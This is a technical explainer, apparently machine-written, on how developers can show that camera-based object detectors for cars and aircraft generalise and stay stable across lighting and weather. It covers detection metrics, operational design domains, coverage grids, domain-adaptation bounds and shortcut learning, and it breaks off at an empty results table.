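# Showing that camera-based neural networks generalise and stay stable across lighting and weather in safety-critical perception

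## What has to be shown, and about what kind of system

A detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class (pedestrian, car, runway) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Carmakers use detectors to find people and vehicles on the road, and aircraft developers are building detectors to find the runway during an approach. Before a machine can brake or land based on those boxes, its developer has to convince a public authority that they will be right often enough in all the lighting and weather conditions in which the machine will operate.

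A detector can miss a pedestrian in fog even when every part of the car works as designed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes under "operational safety" hazards that arise without any fault in the system, from missed or false detections and from disturbances such as fog, rain, shadows and sunlight.

The evidence for a detector has to show that it generalises and that it is stable. A detector generalises if the performance its developer measured also holds on images not used in training. It is stable if its output stays the same, or within a stated tolerance, when the image changes by a small specified amount. Detectors fail to generalise and fail to be stable in different ways, for reasons that depend on how a detector works.

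### One image through a detector

The network receives a 1,280 by 720 pixel colour image as about 2.8 million numbers, three brightness values (red, green and blue) for each of the 921,600 pixels. Dusk lowers nearly all of these values, and fog narrows their range.

The network processes the image through a series of layers. An early layer multiplies each small patch of the image by a set of numbers called weights, and the result is large where the patch contains, for example, a vertical edge. Later layers combine these results into responses to bigger patterns, such as a leg, a wheel, or the outline of a head and shoulders. Engineers call these responses features, and nobody writes them by hand. During training, an algorithm compares the network's boxes with boxes that people have drawn on example images, and repeatedly adjusts millions of weights to reduce the difference. No line of the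 finished program defines a pedestrian, so an assessor can't check the definition by reading the code. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from data.

The network computes candidate boxes from the features, often thousands for one image. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the newest network in the popular YOLO family, distinguishes several designs. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify and refine each one. One-stage detectors, including YOLO, compute boxes and classes over the whole image in a single pass, which is faster. Transformer detectors, which began with DETR, produce all the boxes at once and are trained by pairing each real object with exactly one box.

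In the older designs, one pedestrian typically comes out as a cluster of overlapping boxes. A clean-up routine called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box still left. When two people walk side by side, their true boxes may overlap enough for the routine to delete one of them, even though the network found both. Most detectors built on convolutional networks (the patch-by-patch kind above) still depend on this step, according to Jocher and colleagues, while YOLO26 and the transformer detectors do without it. Anyone judging the evidence needs to know which kind of detector it concerns, because if the detector uses the routine, the developer has to test the routine and its overlap setting too.

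Finally, the software discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold and passes the remaining boxes to the rest of the machine. Whoever deploys the detector chooses this threshold, which isn't learned in training. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) mentions 0.5 as an example. A lower threshold keeps some real pedestrians with poor scores, but also keeps more boxes around shadows and signposts.

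### Misses, false alarms and the benchmark score

Counting errors requires a rule for when a box is correct. Usually the class must be right and the box must overlap the true one, drawn by a person, by enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes share}}{\text{total area that the two boxes cover}}$$

If a true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a detector's box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right, the two share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The detector's box counts as correct under the common limit of 0.5, which *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents off beaches, uses for one of its scores. But it counts as an error under the limit of 0.7 in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based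 aircraft landing. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the overlap limit used to calculate it.

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 50 images that contain 100 pedestrians, using the threshold it will have in service. The detector finds 92 of the pedestrians and returns 15 boxes that don't match any pedestrian.

- Miss rate: 8 of 100 pedestrians, or 8%. Research papers often give the complement, recall, which is 92%.
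- False alarms per image: 15 / 50 = 0.3.
- Precision, the share of returned boxes that are correct: 92 / 107, or about 86%.

The headline number in most research is a different one, mean average precision (mAP). To compute it, an evaluator slides the confidence threshold from high to low, plots precision $P$ against recall $r$, and takes the area under the curve:

$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 P(r)\,dr$$

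mAP is the mean of AP over all classes, and many benchmarks also average it over several overlap limits, from 0.5 to 0.95. It allows networks to be compared without first agreeing on a threshold, but this also makes it a poor basis for a safety claim. Jocher and colleagues report 40.9 to 57.5 mAP for the five sizes of YOLO26 on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, but a reader cannot work out from the 57.5 how many pedestrians the network would miss at dusk with its threshold at 0.5.

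Other averages have similar problems. Pedestrian benchmarks often average the miss rate over many thresholds, and *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) shows that this gives less weight to the range that matters for safety. *EPSM* (2025) criticises the usual detection metrics in general for ignoring speed. This applies to mAP, since missing a parked car lowers the score as much as missing a car that is approaching fast.

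### The data and the operating domain

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) previews its future requirements, defines each set by its use. Developers use training data to set the network's weights. They use validation data to make the choices that training leaves open, such as the number of layers, and commonly to pick the confidence threshold too. They use test data, which must be independent of the training data, to measure the performance of the finished network. The term "validation data" can mislead safety engineers, because they use "validation" to mean a late check of the product against its intended use, and developers use validation data long before that check.

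A test set can easily lose its independence. If neighbouring frames of one video are split between the training and test sets, the test images are near-copies of training images. A developer who looks at the test result, adjusts the network and tests again has also turned the test set into validation data.

Even a clean test result holds only for conditions like those in the test images, so the developer has to state those conditions in an operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which a given driving system is specifically designed, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. EASA applies the term to the machine-learning component and asks for the range and distribution (how often each value occurs) of each operating parameter.

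The distribution of lighting and weather conditions matters because the overall miss rate depends on it. Suppose a network misses 4% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night. The same network's overall miss rate is 6.6% if a tenth of the pedestrians appear at night, and 17% if half do.

A developer who declares a domain must also account for what happens outside it. For vehicles, the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* says the developer must show that the vehicle operates safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, by handing control to a driver or by reducing the risk itself. If the developer can't show enough safety inside the domain, they may have to narrow it.

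### Two ways to fail

A developer might train a detector on recordings from clear days, hold back a tenth of them for testing, and measure a miss rate of 8%. That is a valid estimate for similar images, but after dark the detector might miss a third of the people in front of the car because the images differ from the test images. This is a failure of generalisation, and the difference between the two mixes of images is a distribution shift.

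Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured a closely related case. They took a ready-made YOLO network and, without changing its weights, used clear-day street images to set a confidence threshold that would keep missed objects within a 20% limit. At night the same threshold missed 28 to 36% of objects. Lowering the threshold brought night back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Many real objects at night scored no higher than clutter, so no threshold can separate the two. Night was by far the worst condition. On a different set of images, taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, meeting the same limit produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

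Stability concerns a different event. A pedestrian stands at the kerb at noon. In one frame the box around her scores 0.52 and passes a threshold of 0.5. In the next frame the light has dropped by an amount no human would notice, the score is 0.49, and the box is gone. Nothing about the scene is unfamiliar; the training data may be full of kerbs at noon. EASA defines the stability of a model by a formula:

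$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x') - f(x)\| < \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one and $f$ the network. Whenever the two images differ by less than $\delta$, the two outputs must differ by less than $\varepsilon$. The formula sets no testable requirement until its parts are specified. If $f$ is the confidence score and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the network passes in the case of the pedestrian at the kerb, since her score moved by only 0.03. If $f$ is the final list of boxes, the network fails in the same case, because her score was only 0.02 above the threshold and the drop removed her box.

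The value of $\delta$ must also be small enough that no change it allows alters the right answer. A distant pedestrian may cover 200 of the 921,600 pixels. If $\delta$ limits the total change across the image and is large enough to allow painting out those 200 pixels, the formula requires the detector to return the same answer with and without the pedestrian.

Neither generalisation nor stability implies the other. A network that returns an empty list for every image is perfectly stable but misses every pedestrian. Conversely, a detector could find 92 of the same 100 pedestrians in each of two nearly identical frames but miss a different eight each time. Its miss rate is 8% in both frames, and could be 8% on new images in every kind of weather. Yet 16 pedestrians are detected in only one of the two frames, which the miss rate does not show.

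Measuring a detector's miss rate requires people to label the true objects. A stability test can instead compare the detector's output before and after a change in lighting or weather. This needs no labels, but without them the test can't show whether an output that stayed the same was correct.

### "Stability" and "robustness" in the standards

Terms such as "robustness" have no settled meaning in the field. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) note that computer-vision researchers alone have used "robustness" for plain accuracy on held-out images, generalisation, tolerance of corrupted images and resistance to deliberate attack. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no metrics or limits for robustness. Tamponi and colleagues propose that anyone claiming robustness specify robustness of what (which measure of performance must hold) and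 robustness to what (which changes it must withstand).

EASA's concept paper and the draft standard on neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025), also differ from each other, and a developer of detectors is likely to encounter both.

| Term | EASA | ISO/IEC draft | Meaning from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data | Appears within "distribution-shift robustness", for data from a different distribution | Keeping the measured performance on images outside the training data, with or without a distribution shift |
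| Stability | A small input change causes an output change below a set limit | The output doesn't change at all under a specified perturbation; "sensitivity" covers bounded changes | The output stays the same, or within a stated tolerance, under a stated small change |
| Robustness | Maintained performance under all foreseeable conditions, with generalisation as one part | Maintained performance under any circumstances, with stability as one part | Acceptable performance in adverse, rare or abnormal conditions |

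The first row can badly mislead an assessor. The clear-day detector that fails at night may fully satisfy EASA's definition of generalisation, because night images fall outside its training distribution. EASA covers such images under robustness in adverse conditions. When a developer claims to have shown generalisation, the assessor should ask which conditions the claim covers.

### Who shows what to whom

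The developer, called the manufacturer in road law and the applicant in aviation guidance, must produce the evidence. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the global rules for automated driving that a UN forum approved in June 2026 require manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk. An assessor examines the evidence. Under the European Commission's regulation, this is either the approval authority itself or a technical service that works for it. The authority then accepts or refuses the evidence, and also decides which methods of showing compliance it will accept.

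The order of the work matters. The ISO/IEC draft requires developers to set and justify their pass limits ahead of the assessment, for a good reason: with the results already in hand, one can always find a limit that the detector meets. From start to finish, the steps are these:

1. Describe the operating domain by light and weather, finely enough that a test can target each combination of conditions.
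2. Fix the metrics, the overlap limit, the confidence threshold, and the miss rate and false alarms per image that would count as acceptable.
3. Test the detector on independent images from every part of the domain, whether real, altered or simulated.
4. Work out whether there are enough images to support the claimed rates. Eight misses among 100 pedestrians leave a lot of room for luck.
5. Test how the output responds to small changes of the image and, where the mathematics allows, prove that no change within a stated range can flip it.
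6. Where the detector falls short, retrain it, add another sensor, or exclude the condition from the domain. Retraining produces a new network, which has to go back to step 3.
7. Build a run-time monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the detector's output or the present conditions can be trusted.
8. Present the evidence in a form that the assessor can check and the authority accepts.

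## Describing the operating domain by light and weather

A developer might declare that a detector works in "daylight and light rain". An assessor can't test that claim until someone states how dark the daylight may get and how hard the rain may fall. The developer needs these limits too. Under BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a specification from the British standards body, anyone who names a broad category in an ODD has to comply with everything in it, so "rain" alone would include cloudbursts of more than 100 mm an hour.

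### Operational domain and ODD

ASAM, an association that standardises data formats for vehicle development, warns against confusing the operational design domain (ODD) with the real world. The operational domain is the world as it is, and the ODD is the part that the developer intends the system to handle. If a shuttle bus runs in a town where winter fog sometimes cuts visibility to 80 m, but its ODD requires at least 100 m, the foggiest mornings are in the operational domain but outside the ODD.

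ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying a road vehicle's ODD, adds two more terms (ISO, 2023). The target operational domain is the conditions where the vehicle will be deployed, and the current operational domain is the conditions around it right now. Where the target domain extends beyond the ODD, as it does for the shuttle, ISO expects measures to control the risk.

Aviation uses the same terms differently. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA's "operational domain" describes the whole system and corresponds to what carmakers call the ODD. EASA's own ODD covers only the machine-learning component and needs finer detail. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023)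 describe how engineers derive this ODD by passing the operational domain down through the layers of the system and refining it at each one. For an optical sensor, the parameters can then include brightness, contrast and blur. Engineers have to translate an aircraft-level entry such as "haze" into a range of image contrast before they can choose test images for it.

An ODD needs more than a list of parameters. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, argues that an ODD belongs to one particular system and changes whenever that system's sensors change, so ISO's "ODD taxonomy" actually describes the operational domain. Shakeri builds the ODD from statements that each combine an attribute, a comparison and a value, such as "rain rate < 2.5 mm/h". Each statement is true or false at a given place and time, so an assessor can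 check it against a test record.

### Parameters and units

ISO 34503 sorts operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (things that move). Fog, rain, snow and illumination are environmental conditions. BSI classifies a wet road under scenery, as a property of the road surface, so a developer who reads only the weather clauses will miss wet roads.

The numeric bands below come from BSI's 2020 taxonomy, which informed the ISO standard. BSI withdrew the taxonomy in March 2025 and replaced it with *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to using ISO 34503. The old bands are still a convenient starting point, though BSI explicitly allowed developers to choose different ones for rain.

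| Condition | Measure | BSI's 2020 bands |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient light | Illuminance in lux | Day above 2,000; low ambient light from 1 to 2,000; night below 1 |
| Sun | Height above the horizon in degrees, and direction | In front, behind, left or right |
| Fog and haze | Meteorological optical range in metres | None |
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | Light below 2.5; moderate to 7.6; heavy to 50; violent to 100; cloudburst above 100 |
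| Snowfall | Visibility, as a person estimates it | Light above 1 km; moderate from 0.5 to 1 km; heavy below 0.5 km |
| Road surface | Category | Wet, standing water, flooded, snow, ice and others |
| Lens | Share of the image behind dirt or drops | Not in the taxonomy |

Some limits depend on each other. BSI gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. A yes-or-no checklist can't express that, so the written ODD needs conditional statements as well.

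### Darkness and glare

Illuminance is the amount of visible light falling on each square metre of a surface. A camera pixel measures light by collecting photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next by about $\sqrt{N}$. This noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. A coat 5% brighter than the hedge behind it stands out at 10,000 photons, but at 100 the difference is smaller than the noise in any single pixel.

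A camera can collect more light by exposing for longer, but moving objects then blur. In a 1,280-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a cyclist crossing 20 m ahead at 5 m/s moves about a third of a pixel during a one-millisecond daytime exposure and about 9 pixels during a 33-millisecond night exposure.

BSI's middle band is much too wide for this purpose. It includes streets at both 10 lux and 1,000 lux, yet at the same exposure the camera receives a hundredth of the light on the darker street, with ten times the relative noise. The place of measurement also matters, since a lux reading from the roof of the car is a poor guide to the light on a pedestrian standing between two lamps. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) labels scenes by time of day and artificial lighting instead of illuminance, because illuminance varied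 so much in the night-time readings it cites from a junction with street lights. It seems better to record both illuminance and these labels.

Too much light also destroys information, through saturation. Each pixel has a maximum value, 255 in many image formats, and any brighter light is recorded as that same value. A pedestrian in front of a low sun can vanish into a uniform white patch, and no later processing can recover the lost detail. Strong light also bounces between the surfaces inside the lens and spreads a pale veil, called flare, over parts of the image far from the sun.

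Whether this happens depends on the angle $\theta$ between the sun and the direction in which the camera points. For a level camera,

$$\cos\theta = \cos(\text{sun height}) \times \cos(\text{sideways angle to the sun})$$

When the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon and 20 degrees to the side, it is 22 degrees off the camera's axis and inside the image from the camera described above. At 40 degrees to the side it is outside the image, although BSI's category "in front" could cover both positions. Software can compute the angle from the vehicle's time, position and heading, so developers can add it to old recordings. Oncoming headlights need a separate entry because they cause glare even when there is no sun.

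### Fog

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and scatter other daylight into its path. This added light is the airlight. The Koschmieder law combines the two effects:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

$I$ is the brightness that reaches the camera, $J$ the brightness of the object in clear air, $A$ the airlight and $d$ the distance. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and $\beta$ is the rate at which the fog removes that light.

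The meteorological optical range, $V$, determines $\beta$. BSI defines $V$ as the path length over which a beam falls to 5% of its original strength. Setting $e^{-\beta V} = 0.05$ gives $\beta = \ln 20 / V \approx 3/V$.

For a pedestrian 50 m away, an optical range of 100 m gives $\beta$ = 0.03 per metre and $t = e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22. A range of 500 m gives $t = e^{-0.3}$, or about 0.74. If the pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40 in clear air, the wall behind has 120 and the airlight is 200, then in the thicker fog the coat comes out at about 164 and the wall at 182. Both are brighter, but the difference between them has shrunk from 80 to 18, which is 22% of the original. The airlight adds the same amount to both and cancels out, so the fraction of the difference that remains is $t$. The added light also adds photon noise, which makes the remaining difference harder to detect.

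Contrast depends on distance as much as on the fog. In fog with an optical range of 100 m, a pedestrian 25 m away keeps 47% of their contrast. An operational design domain (ODD) that states an optical range without a required detection distance therefore doesn't specify how difficult the detection task is.

The simple law assumes uniform fog lit by daylight. At night, a car's headlights light the fog most strongly close to the car, so a single value of $A$ no longer works. The brightness values must also be proportional to the light received. In ordinary image files they usually aren't, because the camera has applied a tone curve that has to be undone first.

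### Rain, snow, wet roads and the lens

A raindrop 2 mm across falls at roughly 6.5 m/s, so it falls about 6.5 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure and appears as a streak. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises camera tests showing that rain can reduce image clarity and alter edges, brightness and contrast.

Rain rate alone poorly describes how rain affects camera images, because the same rate can come from many small drops or fewer large ones. The rate also varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so BSI requires developers to state the time and area over which they averaged it.

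Artificial rain on a test track can also differ from its nominal rate. Xia and colleagues report that a setting of 50 mm/h at the CARISSMA rain field produced an average of 31.2 mm/h, and a setting of 101 mm/h at the PAVIN platform produced about 83 mm/h. A PAVIN test logged as a cloudburst would therefore have taken place in what BSI calls "violent rain". In their own experiment, the rain along two test paths through an area of only 2.4 by 7.2 m was equivalent to 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h of real rain. An assessor should ask for the rate measured along the camera's line of sight, and for the drop sizes if the developer has them.

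BSI grades snowfall by visibility because a meaningful snowfall rate is hard to measure. The grades apply only when snow alone reduces visibility. When snow and fog occur together, the developer can record the optical range and note the snow separately.

A wet road reflects headlights, signs and sometimes people, which then appear upside down below the real ones. These reflections can continue after the rain stops because the road is still wet, so road wetness needs its own parameter, separate from rainfall. BSI offers only categories of wetness, but a developer who wants a number can measure the depth of the water film.

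A water drop on the lens or windscreen bends light like a small, badly focused lens, blurring or displacing the part of the scene behind it. It can stay in place for seconds and spoil the view of the same pedestrian in frame after frame, whereas a falling drop is gone by the next frame. Mud on the glass also spoils the view, and it doesn't evaporate. BSI's taxonomy has no entry for the state of the lens, presumably because it describes the surroundings and not the vehicle. ISO 34503 has an annex on adding aspects internal to the vehicle, and Kaakai and colleagues include wear and sensor faults among their "system health" parameters. The operating domain of any system that relies on a camera should include the state of the lens.

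### Dividing the domain into cells

Testing every possible value of these parameters is impossible, so developers cut each range into a few states. A condition cell is one combination of states. A small grid for a pedestrian detector could look like this:

- Light, 5 states: day with the sun outside the picture, day with a low sun inside it, dusk or dawn, night with street lights, night without.
- Visibility, 4 states: optical range above 500 m, 200 to 500 m, 100 to 200 m, below 100 m.
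- Precipitation, 4 states: none, light rain, heavier rain, snow.
- Road, 3 states: dry, wet, covered in snow or ice.
- Lens, 3 states: clean, drops, dirt.

That makes 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 720 cells. The visibility limits are unevenly spaced in metres so that each state covers roughly a quarter of the contrast scale for a pedestrian at 50 m. At that distance, the limits correspond to 74%, 47% and 22% of the clear-air contrast. Equal steps in metres would put most of the cells in thin haze that hardly changes the image.

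Some cells can't occur. If a road counts as "wet" or "covered" from the first drops or flakes on its surface, rain or snow never falls on a dry road. This rules out the 180 cells that combine a dry road with one of three precipitation states, across all states of light, visibility and lens, and leaves 540.

*Bridging Data-Driven and Knowledge-Driven Approaches for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2023) criticises simulators for setting cloud, rain, fog and illumination independently. It proposes constraints: heavy rain typically needs a lot of cloud, and thick fog or cloud should limit the light. These are sensible for generating plausible scenes, but deleting cells because of them is risky. A shower can fall in low sunshine, and low sun can shine through fog. If a fog bank reaches 10 m above the camera and the sun is 10 degrees high, sunlight crosses about 58 m of fog. At an optical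 range of 100 m, about 18% of the direct beam gets through, easily enough to saturate a camera. Deleting the combination of low sun and visibility below 200 m would remove 54 cells, including some of the most dangerous ones.

The developer can also exclude cells from the ODD without claiming that they never occur. Excluding optical ranges below 100 m removes another 135 cells and leaves 405. ISO still calls for tests outside the ODD, to make sure the system isn't used in conditions it wasn't designed for.

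### The German Aerospace Center's procedure

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center turn this kind of record-keeping into a fixed five-step procedure. They wrote the paper with EASA's planned requirement for complete coverage in mind.

1. Group related parameters. Their example is to merge the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter, as the grid above does. The developer then has to check that the merger hides no difference that matters for safety.
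2. Find the dependencies between parameters, and separate those that follow from physical law from those that show up only as statistical patterns in data.
3. Turn the dependencies into constraints that remove combinations. A physical law can remove a combination outright. Removing one because it is merely rare requires the authority's consent.
4. Cut each remaining parameter into bins, with finer bins where it affects safety more.
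5. Compare the bins with the tests already run, list the empty combinations, and create new tests for them until none are left.

The measure of coverage is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|B_{\text{reduced, covered}}|}{|B_{\text{reduced}}|}$$

where $B_{\text{reduced}}$ is the set of combinations left after step 3, divided into bins. The numerator counts those that contain at least one test. Coverage is sufficient only when the ratio equals 1.

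Stefani and colleagues tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are quantities such as the height difference between two aircraft and the time until they are closest, not images. The full grid had 55,296,000 combinations. Holding the other aircraft in level flight and ignoring the previous advice cut it to 192,000. Two constraints then removed 60.2% of those, leaving 76,416. The first removed combinations ruled out by the maximum rate of climb or descent. For example, aircraft 1,000 feet apart in height can't come dangerously close within 10 seconds. The second removed combinations in which the aircraft were already moving apart.

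The existing data, almost two million rows, covered 3.36% of the grid before the constraints and 2.62% after. Coverage fell because the constraints removed more than two-thirds of the combinations that had data. Even a large dataset can therefore mostly cover combinations that don't matter.

A 60% reduction is unlikely for a camera. The limit on height difference follows from simple mechanics, and few rules about weather are that strict; the pedestrian grid lost only a quarter of its cells. Stefani and colleagues also skipped the grouping step, which a camera developer would need most, because their case had so few parameters. The method applies only to parameters with a natural order, such as illuminance. Unordered categories, such as "drops" and "dirt" on a lens, need separate treatment.

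### Objections to coverage

Choosing the width of a cell takes judgement. Stefani and colleagues used expert knowledge to set their bins and assumed equal importance across each range. In the pedestrian grid, contrast at 50 m runs from 22% to 47% of its clear-air value within the "100 to 200 m" visibility state, and a developer could fill that state entirely with images taken at visibilities near 200 m. They can check whether a cell is too wide by splitting it in half and seeing whether the miss rates clearly differ.

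Using finer cells or adding parameters soon produces too many cells to test. Two more parameters with four states each would turn 540 cells into 8,640, and how many tests each cell needs is a separate statistical question. Treating all cells alike also puts effort into combinations that a vehicle might meet once in ten years. Weighting cells by how often they occur reduces the work, but it neglects the rare conditions in which detectors tend to be weakest.

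A harder problem is that the list of parameters may omit one that matters. ASAM accepts that a list of attributes can never be exhaustive, and treats an ODD as complete only relative to the list behind it. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that fall inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if the developer had included one more parameter. Street lighting could produce such data. Lux weights light by the sensitivity of the human eye, so an orange sodium lamp and a white LED can give the same reading but very different signals in a camera's blue channel. A detector tested under one kind of lamp would encounter the other in a cell already marked as covered. No coverage ratio can reveal this, because the missing parameter is in neither the numerator nor the denominator. The most likely clue is failures in road trials that the listed parameters don't explain.

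Even with the right list, the detector can fail in a covered cell. One image of a pedestrian 10 m away is enough to cover a fog cell, but it gives almost no evidence about how the detector handles a pedestrian at 50 m. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this with a model from software testing, in which a test must reach a fault, trigger it, and make the effect visible in the output, and covering a cell achieves only the first. They also note that coverage concerns the parameters of the world, not the features inside the network. Two scenes with nearly identical lux, fog and rain readings can produce quite different features, and the detector may find the pedestrian in one and miss them in the other.

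## Why a detector fails in conditions it was not trained on

A detector's features come from training, and training has a narrow aim. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make one average as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ training images, $y_i$ is its set of hand-drawn boxes, and the loss increases as the network's boxes differ more from these. If all the images show clear days, the sum includes no night images, so two sets of weights that produce the same boxes by day have the same loss, even if one would find every pedestrian at night and the other none.

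Adding a few night images may not help much. Suppose they make up 1% of the training set. A change to the weights that lowers the loss by 0.5 on each night image but raises it by 0.006 on each day image slightly increases the average loss, so training to minimise that average works against the change.

Some of what a network learns from daytime images still applies at night, because objects such as wheels keep their shape, but it is difficult to know how much.

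### A bound on the error in new conditions

The classic theorem on this comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the training conditions the source domain and the new conditions the target domain. For a classifier $h$ from a family of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

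The theorem is easiest to follow for a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a small crop from a street image contains a pedestrian. In this example, the source is daytime images and the target is night-time images.

- $\epsilon_T$ and $\epsilon_S$ are the shares of night crops and day crops that the network gets wrong. The developer can measure $\epsilon_S$ on ordinary test data.
- $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the distance between the domains. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains it through disagreement: take two classifiers and see how often they disagree in each domain. Half the distance is the largest gap between the two disagreement rates that any pair in the family can produce. If two networks disagree on 2% of day crops and 40% of night crops, this term is at least 0.38.
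- $\lambda$ is the best joint error, the lowest total of day error and night error that any single network in the family can reach. It is large if night crops hold too little information, or if the same appearance means different things by day and by night.

With a day error of 0.05, a distance term of 0.38 and a $\lambda$ of 0.10, the theorem limits the night error to at most 0.53, which is above the 0.50 expected from tossing a coin. The true night error might still be 0.08, because the theorem gives only an upper bound.

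Even this ceiling is hard to compute. The distance term requires a search over all pairs of networks with millions of weights each, and such a large family probably contains a pair that agrees by day and disagrees almost everywhere at night. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating $\lambda$ usually takes labelled images from the target domain, but a developer who has enough labelled night images can measure the night error directly. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds of this kind on image classification and found them all vacuous, meaning too loose to rule anything out. Newer statistical techniques tightened the bounds a lot, but finding a tight bound that a developer can compute for deep networks remains an unsolved problem.

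The theorem is still useful for judging arguments. Some training methods shrink the distance term by pushing a network to produce similar features for day and night images. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that $\lambda$ can grow in the process. A network could make its day and night features match by discarding whatever distinguishes a dark coat from a dark hedge. So an assessor shouldn't accept matching features as evidence of a low night error.

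There is some evidence that training one network on several conditions doesn't reduce its accuracy in any of them. *ACDC* (2021) presents 4,006 Swiss driving images, divided equally between fog, night, rain and snow, and tests networks that label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The score is mean IoU, the overlap measure applied to pixels. HRNet, one of these networks, scored higher in each condition when trained on all four than when trained on that condition alone. Night still had the lowest score, 65.3 against 77.7 in rain.

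### Cues that hold only in the training images

A network can reach a low training loss by learning a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images of the same kind very well, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, because it had learned to classify them by position.

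No test on images of the original kind could have exposed this, because the rule about corners was true in those images too. Photographs contain similar regularities. Cows usually stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. On a sunny street, nearly every pedestrian has a shadow attached to their feet. A detector that partly relies on the shadow would pass any test on sunny images and do worse under cloud.

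Researchers have changed their minds about which cues networks use most. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) combined a cat's outline with an elephant's skin texture. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, classified the image as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence. For years afterwards, researchers assumed in many papers that convolutional networks recognise texture and mostly ignore shape.

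Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment put shape at a disadvantage, partly because the elephant skin also covered the background. They instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When a filter smoothed away the texture, ResNet-50, an older network, kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. So the network depended mainly on local shape.

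This correction still leaves reason for concern about fog and darkness, which reduce contrast along those small contours. That link is an inference, since Burgert and colleagues tested neither fog nor detectors. They found that the dependence isn't built into the architecture, because a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy after the same shuffling. Large models trained on images paired with text came closest to human behaviour. They also cite earlier work in which neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicted generalisation. Developers can therefore use cue tests to look for weaknesses, but not as a substitute for testing in fog.

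### Equal test scores, different networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, so shortcuts in the data can't be the whole problem. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number from which software generates the starting weights and other random choices. They also ran the final stage of training 30 times for BiT, a much larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

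| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
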